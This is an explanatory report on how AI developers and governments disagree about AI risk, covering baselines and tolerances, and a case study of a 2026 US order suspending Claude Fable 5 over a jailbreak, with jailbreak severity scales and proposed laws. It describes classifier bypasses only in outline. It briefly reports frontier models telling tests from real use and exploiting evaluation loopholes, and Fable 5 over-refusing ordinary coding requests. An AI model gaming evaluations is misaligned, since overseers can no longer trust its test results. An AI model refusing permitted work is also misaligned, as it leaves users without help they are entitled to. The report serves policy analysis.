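# How AI Developers and Governments Handle Disagreement About AI Risk

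## What it means to disagree about the risk of an AI system

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. Companies make these judgements before they release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and some governments now make their own. Companies and governments often reach different conclusions about the same system. Sometimes they disagree because one side has better data. In other cases they have answered different questions, and would still disagree even if they shared every test result.

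### How an assessment works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk over time, turns this definition into a calculation by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adding up the products over a stated period. The result applies to a model in a particular setting, so the risk can change if the data, the computing power or the conditions of use change.

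*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into steps taken from older safety industries. Consider a model that might help criminals break into computers. Assessors first name the hazard, or source of possible harm, which here is a model that can write working attack code. They test the model's capability by giving it an attacker's tasks and counting how often it completes them. They estimate likelihood, which depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they would succeed with the model's help. They also estimate severity, the damage a successful break-in does. Then they compare the result with their tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to accept. If the risk is too high, they hold the model back or add safeguards against harmful use, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

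Older industries express risk tolerance as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance at which a developer has said it will act. These thresholds use what a model can do as a proxy for how likely and how bad the harm would be, and they tend to leave out facts about the outside world, such as who the attackers are and what they already have.

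Several bodies carry out these steps. Developers test their own models and usually decide for themselves whether to release them. National AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models for their governments. Regulators set duties and, where the law allows, enforce them. Outside evaluators, such as companies, non-profits or academics, test models at a developer's invitation or on their own initiative. This arrangement favours developers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, notes that even the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets most providers evaluate their own systems, and requires an external evaluation only where the AI is a product or a safety component of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the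 science for governments, AI companies often decide how much risk to tolerate as well, though the law can prohibit some risks outright.

### Five things to disagree about

Two people who carefully assess an AI system's risk can still disagree about the evidence, the baseline for comparison, how much risk is tolerable, which harms count, or who has the authority to decide.

The most familiar disputes are over evidence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) trace the split between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers partly to how much uncertainty a person accepts before acting, and partly to what they count as evidence. When a current system fails in an odd way, one researcher sees an early sign of problems in more advanced systems, while another thinks that extrapolation is unwarranted. More testing can only partly settle such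 disputes, because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses. A low score on a dangerous task can therefore reassure a developer but not a government institute.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond the baseline, which is what people could already do without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to measure both. It first estimates the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, drawing on historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small firm, and assumes for the second estimate that every attacker makes full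 use of AI. Subtracting the baseline is easy if developers agree on what it is, but they do not. Ziosi and colleagues found them comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Some risks, such as a system escaping its operators' control, have no baseline.

The tolerable level of risk is a value judgment, so no experiment could have determined the aviation industry's limit of one in a billion. The level may also depend on the benefits a party expects. Some developers, including Meta, assess benefits alongside risks, so a company that expects large benefits from its model has a reason to accept more risk. A government accountable for the people harmed may not expect the same benefits.

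People can also disagree about which harms count. Capability tests suit break-ins and weapons better than discrimination or damage to fundamental rights, which may never show up in a model's performance. The Knight essay goes further, arguing that assessors reduce hazards (the possibility of harm) without checking whether they reduce the harm people actually suffer. It compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina. Treating the broken levee as the hazard led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. An assessor who takes this view can accept every result from a model test and still think the test measured the wrong thing.

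People also disagree about who has the right to decide. The Knight essay collects arguments against leaving decisions to companies: they lack independence, they represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders, and their internal routines can filter out the risk information that a regulator wants. Other scholars cited in the essay think companies must do the job because governments lack the expertise and resources. This dispute is easily mistaken for the others. A company may object to a government's figures when it actually rejects the government's right to act on them, and the reverse also happens.

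### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, attackers make 100 attempts a year to break into a certain kind of computer system. With existing tools, 2% of the attempts succeed, and a new model's help raises that to 3%. Everyone has agreed to tolerate up to 2 successes a year.

A government assessor and a developer can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a model is too risky. Suppose they expect three successful attempts to cause harm if the model is released and two if it isn't, and the tolerance is two. The assessor fails the model because the total of three exceeds the tolerance, while the developer passes it because the model adds only one. They disagree about whether the tolerance applies to all harm or only to the harm the model adds, and better testing of the model would not settle that.

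Each way of counting has an awkward side. Under the total count, existing tools have already used up the whole allowance, so a model that added one break-in in a century would fail. Had the old success rate been 2.5%, a model that added nothing at all would fail too, and keeping it off the market would prevent no harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the corresponding case for marginal risk in judging open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter them: if such a model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds little risk. (The framework also concedes that a comparison at the moment of release leaves open how much harm follows later.)

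The problem with the marginal count appears when we extend the example to more models. Suppose two more are released, and each raises the success rate by one percentage point.

| | Successes a year | Added since the previous model | Added since before any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 2 | – | – |
| First model | 3: fails | 1: passes | 1: passes |
| Second model | 4: fails | 1: passes | 2: passes |
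| Third model | 5: fails | 1: passes | 3: fails |

If each developer takes the latest model as its baseline, every release can pass while total risk keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues note that this is usually called the "boiling frog". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It considers the danger greatest for open-weight models, because a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published parameters. Competition makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds, wherever AI worsens an existing danger. Yet it also describes how companies that take into account the models they expect from rivals could each act recklessly because they expect the others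 to. Microsoft already does something close to this. Its safety framework weighs what a model adds over currently available tools, including open-weight models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

Fixing the baseline at the time before any model existed stops the drift, as the last column shows. This seems the most defensible option, but it is hard on the third developer, whose model fails even though it adds exactly as much risk as each of the two that passed. The parties also need to say whether they measure increases in absolute or relative terms, since a move from 2 successes to 3 can be described as "one more" or "50% more". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in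 deaths from shark attacks.

### Setting the question aside

The government and the developer in the example do not have to settle what the tolerance means. They could agree that the developer will release the model with a filter on attack code and will report break-ins every month. The developer might accept because the filter is cheap, and the government because the filter may reduce the total number of break-ins.

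In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) uses the title phrase for cases where people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they look for agreement on something more particular. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, added the reverse case, where people agree on an abstract formula such as freedom of speech and leave open what it requires.

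Stix and Maas brought this idea to AI policy, where people could agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. They recommend it when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve, at least in the time available, and the parties urgently need to act on an issue they share. One candidate they give is norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse. A researcher who fears fraud today and one who fears very advanced systems in thirty years can support the same norm. Stix and Maas admit that their recommendation assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debate will not be resolved soon, and a critic could dispute both assumptions.

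Chinese diplomacy has a similar formula, usually translated as seeking common ground while reserving differences. It comes from the 1955 Asian-African Conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where communist, anti-communist and non-aligned governments met. In his *Supplementary Speech of Premier Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* (1955), China's premier told the delegates to seek common ground "while keeping our differences", which meant that nobody had to give up a view. He said China could have put Taiwan and China's seat at the United Nations on the agenda, but he had left them off because they would drag the conference into disputes without any solution. *Partners May Have Differences, But They Seek Common Ground* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, translates the formula as "shelving" differences, which is a little stronger.

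The two traditions take opposite approaches, though people often treat them as one idea. In Sunstein's 1995 account, lawyers set aside principles and agree on particulars. Zhou instead kept a broad principle, opposition to colonialism, and dropped the particulars. The difference matters for AI because Stix and Maas single out agreement on vague principles as the worst outcome. A sentence such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything and makes the real disagreement harder to discuss.

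The main objection to setting a question aside is that it can come back in a crisis, when the parties are least able to deal with it. Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle because nobody has examined the disagreement, so nobody knows where the practical agreement stops. Suppose that 3 break-ins occur in the first year of the invented agreement. The government thinks the model has passed the limit, the developer thinks the model has used half its allowance, and they must answer the original question with victims in the news. Anthropic and the US government had a real dispute of this sort over Claude Fable 5, when they judged the same jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) differently.

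At the Bandung conference, several delegations wanted to condemn Soviet influence in Eastern Europe as a new colonialism, and China refused. In *Zhou Enlai’s Telegram to the CCP Central Committee and Mao Zedong* (1955), sent six days after the conference closed, Zhou listed three ways to handle the dispute: adopt wording loose enough for everyone, put both motions on record, or announce that the conference had failed to agree. The delegates chose the loose wording, "colonialism in all manifestations". The ambiguity ended before they went home, because Turkey and Iraq gave the phrase their own reading in the closing speeches. Zhou still counted the result a success, and he had some reason to, since the conference got its declaration on peace.

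### Examining the question together

The alternative is joint assessment, in which the disagreeing parties examine the same evidence or run the same test together. It needs shared access, a shared test and a shared scale.

Access means that both sides work on the same version of the model with its safeguards in the same state, since a model can behave very differently with its filters off. A shared test means the same tasks, the same number of tries and the same rule for what counts as success. Most of the difficulty lies in the scale. After a joint test, both sides could accept the 3% in the invented example and still disagree about the risk. To make progress, they have to agree on the baseline and the meaning of the tolerance, preferably before they see the result. This is slow work between rival states. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, proposes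 that the two countries promote risk tiers and assessment frameworks that a wider range of countries could accept, with informal talks among scholars, think tanks and retired officers to prepare for official ones.

One objection to negotiating a scale is that it takes time, and delay benefits whichever party prefers the status quo, such as a developer whose model is already on sale or a government that has banned one. The other objection is that testing can expose secrets. To find out whether a model helps attackers, testers may need to see the attacks it produces and where its safeguards fail, which is also the information a rival company or hostile state would most like to have. The parties can limit the exposure by sharing only their methods or by practising on a public model, but then they learn less about the system in dispute.

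Whether to assess a risk jointly or set the question aside depends partly on what the dispute is about. Joint assessment suits disputes over evidence, and can help with disputes over baselines if the parties are willing to negotiate one. If they disagree about how much risk is tolerable or which harms matter, there may be nothing to test, and setting the question aside may be the only way to act. Neither response settles who has the authority to decide, which usually takes a law or one side giving way.

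### When an arrangement is durable

Both responses can produce a shared risk agenda, a set of dangers that the parties have agreed to act on or study together. Such an agenda is durable if the parties keep running the tests, holding the meetings or sending the reports through a change of government, commercial rivalry or a new incident. It has not lasted if the text remains in place but nobody uses it. An agenda that has yet to face any of these shocks is untested, however old it is.

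Legal force, fixed meetings and permanent staff might each make an agenda last. Legal force binds later governments too, although states can leave treaties and legislatures can amend laws. Fixed meetings mean that nobody has to make an awkward first approach after a quarrel. The new US–China dialogue on AI has at least set its first talks for November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Permanent staff keep the records and personal contacts when ministers and chief executives change. The Bandung conference had hardly any of this. It only recommended that its sponsors consider another meeting, and nobody proposed a permanent body, because India and Burma had told Zhou beforehand that they thought one unnecessary.

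The remaining device, a common scale, is the only one that bears directly on the invented example. If the government and the developer had written down in advance which successes count against the limit, and from what starting point, they would both interpret the third break-in the same way. Without that, a treaty, a calendar and a secretariat would give them a better forum for their disagreement but would not resolve it.

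## Claude Fable 5: the US government and Anthropic judge the same jailbreak

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its newest models, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. The government had learned of a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5, and treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic studied what it believed to be the same finding and concluded that it gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. The government lifted the order after eighteen days. Most of the technical record comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in a low estimate of the risk.

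### The order and its reversal

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as safe for general use and more capable than any model it had previously offered to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would presumably have access to the same abilities.

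The most important of those safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering when a request or a reply looks dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, so Anthropic sets them to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who tricks the classifiers may therefore get only a harmless answer, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

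Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had used export controls, which limit the technologies foreigners may receive. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

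Export controls are an odd way to recall an unsafe product. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. It became a worldwide shutdown only because it was hard in practice to tell American users from foreign ones.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* said it was unclear whether the EU would be among them.

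### Two assessments

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. It led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government and Anthropic appear to agree on these facts, but they disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little risk. In its 12 June statement, it said that the vulnerabilities were already known, minor and relatively simple, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It tested this more widely over the next two weeks and reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also asked a range of models to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.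 Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only work within the safety margin, which defenders do every day, and none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5.

This is strong evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. The same technique might produce harder vulnerabilities in other trials, and a comparison limited to the reported flaws would not reveal that. Anthropic's post also gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models found the flaws as reliably as Fable 5 did. However, the government knew of Amazon's report and could have repeated the comparison, so a false claim would have been risky.

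The government's side is much harder to reconstruct. According to Anthropic, the 12 June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A US official confirmed to the press that the directive existed. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, gives the fullest reported explanation. It says Amazon had shared a report with the Trump administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that this prompted White House concern about China's access to the model.

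RANE says the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic says it reached harmless material at the edge of Fable 5's safeguards. The two products share a model, so both accounts could describe the same technique. An official who sees Fable 5 as Mythos 5 with safeguards will be alarmed by any way around them, whatever it produced first. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced. Both approaches are reasonable, but they require different evidence. To answer the official, Anthropic would have had to show that the jailbreak couldn't be extended to harmful material, and testing Haiku 4.5 is irrelevant to that.

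The reported worry about China also depends on what Chinese models can already do. If Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, then the outputs in Amazon's report gave China nothing it didn't already have. In that case, the worry makes sense only if officials expected the technique to produce more than Amazon had reported.

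Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. At launch, it had said that jailbreaks would happen and that it aimed to keep them narrow or expensive. In the weeks before the launch, it had tested the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations for thousands of hours in total, and none of the testers found a universal jailbreak. No published document records what the government had agreed to accept before it ordered the withdrawal.

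The two sides were closer on the government's authority than their disagreement suggested. Anthropic, which had a separate dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models, complied with the order and said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. But it objected that this power should come from a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

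### A filter that both sides could accept

Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the report and the evidence together over about two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much.

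CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The trade press took this from Anthropic's post, so it is a second-hand report of CAISI's view. If the report is accurate, it is a little embarrassing for the department, because the praise covers the safeguards in place when the department issued its order.

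The new filter probably did not make anyone much safer. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who hits the filter loses little. The filter is more useful under the government's apparent view, because it closes one known route to the stronger model. Each side could support the filter for its own reasons, as in the invented example of the attack-code filter. Anthropic agreed to the filter but never withdrew its view that the finding was minor.

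In the settlement, the parties assessed the evidence together but set aside the question of whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in security-related areas, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It made these promises in a company blog post, with no penalty for breaking them.

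### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The affair had shown that there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote that developers had no standard for deciding which findings to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber made the same point in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The newsletter argued that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first. It added that the software industry took two decades to learn this, while AI developers were learning it in months.

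Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic worked on the draft with Glasswing partners, a group that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The descriptions in the table follow Anthropic's.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
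|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Output at the level of an expert, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
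| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both concern expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps a professional hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can carry out might still produce output that greatly helps a professional hacker, and it would then score high on the first axis and low on the third.

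The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic means the levels to be exponential, each several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Raters may raise the calculated level, for instance because the jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes worse in combination with another open finding, but they may never lower it.

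### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case where someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in logging software that a vast number of programs use.

The example assumes that when the flaw first became public, in December 2021, no other tool or model could have found it. The jailbroken model would therefore give an attacker something nobody else had, so the capability gain would be high and the rater would go on to the other three axes. Even if the technique worked only on this flaw and scored zero for breadth, the rater could raise the final level, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

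If the same jailbreak happened today, the model would behave the same way and find the same flaw. But Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain would be zero, scoring would stop, and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. As Anthropic says of its own example, the level changed because the baseline moved.

This is surely the right way to decide what to fix first. A developer with one team of engineers shouldn't spend the weekend on a jailbreak that only does what a free scanner can do. But as a guide to total danger, it has the same weakness as the latest-model baseline in the invented break-in example, because each release can lower the scores of later jailbreaks even if the release was a mistake.

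The baseline also affects what Fable 5 will do for an ordinary user. Anthropic aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It puts vulnerabilities that those models can find in a lower-risk category, where it expects to allow many requests. When a competitor releases a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities, a request can move into the lower-risk category even though neither the request nor Fable 5 has changed.

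By Anthropic's account, other widely available models produced the same results as in the Amazon finding. If so, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, the lowest class on the scale, yet the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of users over it.

A sceptical official might reject the score of zero, perhaps because the weaker models needed more attempts. The rater would then have to score the other axes. Anthropic calls the technique narrow, which would keep its breadth score low, and its discoverability score would be zero if Amazon kept it confidential. The total would probably still be small. To reach a high level, the official would have to show that the technique gave access to much more than the report contained, which was the original point of dispute.

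Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and its own case scores zero on it, which is convenient for the company. However, Anthropic had made the same argument on the night of the order, before it had published any scale, and marginal risk was a common way to judge AI models well before this dispute. The draft records a principle the company already held, but it does not show that the government was wrong to hold a different one.

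### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its four factors, which Kumari lists in *Explained* as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, closely resemble Anthropic's. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and said it would test the framework on different jailbreaks.

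*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's framework rates each factor from 0 to 3 and combines severity with likelihood. Capability gain then sets a floor and a ceiling for the result. In Anthropic's draft, a capability gain of zero ended the scoring, but any gain above zero was only one of four numbers in a sum, so a technique with a small gain could still score high by being broad, easy and public. The Forum's ceiling prevents that, and its floor ensures that a technique with a very large gain keeps a serious rating even when it is obscure and hard to use. Because capability gain now limits every score, the baseline it is measured against matters more than it did in Anthropic's draft.

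The Forum's framework also uses a moving baseline. A year earlier, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had called the choice of baseline an open question that harmonised practice across the industry might help to resolve. The members have now agreed on a baseline for jailbreaks, though agreement among developers doesn't make it the right one for everybody else. The same report said that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires inclusive public discussion.

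### What the scales leave to governments

A common scale gives people one way to describe a finding. If Amazon found another bypass, its researchers, Anthropic and CAISI could score it on the same four questions. Any disagreement would then be about a specific question, whereas in June they were arguing about whether an entire model was safe.

The scales don't specify what a government should do at each level, and no level corresponds to a recall. Anthropic proposes to use its draft to calibrate its own response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start work on countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The scales also don't specify who does the scoring. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to find the capability gain low, and the evidence needed to check the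 rating may be too sensitive to publish.

Both also cover only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen would fall outside them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic runs a locked-down reporting programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks but an open one for cyber. It attributes the difference to outside pressure, since the severity of the risk does not seem to explain it. The criticism is fair, although a company might also have good reasons to keep biological findings quieter.

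Another gap in the scales has become more obvious since June. They measure what a person gains by defeating a model's safeguards, but they don't cover attacks that an AI agent launches without being asked, which alarmed officials most later in the year.

### Secret tests before release

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a gentler approach. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the framework explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Anthropic had spent about ten weeks working with officials on this approach. The later order used a different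 law to force Fable 5 off the market after its release.

Few outsiders know what the framework contains. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including the review process itself, what would count as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary. In early August a White House official said the work was complete, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. Developers were to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper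 software. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist agreed that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but thought the critics expected too much of the framework. In his view, the science is too young for anybody to certify a model as safe, and the real use of the tests is to give the government a head start on new abilities, including offensive ones that it would want to keep private anyway. That is a plausible reason to keep the results secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the rules secret. A developer that doesn't know what result would trouble the government cannot plan for it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based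 Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, makes a related complaint that the country should not have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes outputs where it could have verifiable evidence.

It is also unclear whether the framework would have prevented the June dispute. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's finding still led to the order. Thirty days of testing can make such a surprise less likely, but somebody will still have to judge the jailbreaks found afterwards.

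### A hazard scale set by the state

By November several people wanted to replace the voluntary arrangement with law. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, and again after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That exception is a sensible way to stop a regulator from blocking a product by doing nothing.

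*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author or sponsor, argues that AI has no common standard for measuring danger, so a handful of developers write their own rules with almost no oversight. Developers' thresholds for holding a model back do differ. The paper proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control do for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together and attach required safeguards to each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

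Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards match the hazard. The proposal bases this on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. It limits the examiners to national security, so they would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. A third part would apply something like the safety rules for weapons to military AI, with civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

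CJS rates a particular jailbreak against what attackers can already do. The hazard scale would instead rate the model, and its level would determine how well the company must guard it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, so they might well share a level, and a gap in Fable 5's safeguards would count as a failure to meet the requirement even if it only gave users something that Haiku 4.5 could do. Officials seem to have taken a similar view in June. The scale would also avoid the sliding baseline, because a model would not become less hazardous when a rival released an equally dangerous one.

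That strictness has the same drawback as the total count in the invented example, because companies could end up guarding abilities that any criminal can download. The proposal doesn't say whether its levels would be absolute or relative to existing tools. The comparison with nuclear material is of limited help here, because an inspector can measure the amount of plutonium in a building and nobody can distribute it over the internet. Six months also looks short for agencies to agree on a question that the developers called open for years.

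Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make an order like the one of 12 June very difficult. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, a finding like that would fall far short of the threshold. The government would also have to give a judge its reasons, which it did not have to do in June. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the outline Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November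 included government authority to block models that independent testing finds unsafe.

California may act first. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 18 November 2026) reported that a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended state safety standards and a power for officials to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also suggested that the state might assign auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

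Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican support, but according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they are likely to struggle to pass an AI law because Congress moves slowly and Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. He has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Until a law passes, the Commerce Department still has the export controls it used in June, and no published rule specifies how serious a jailbreak must be before it uses them again.

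## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over military use

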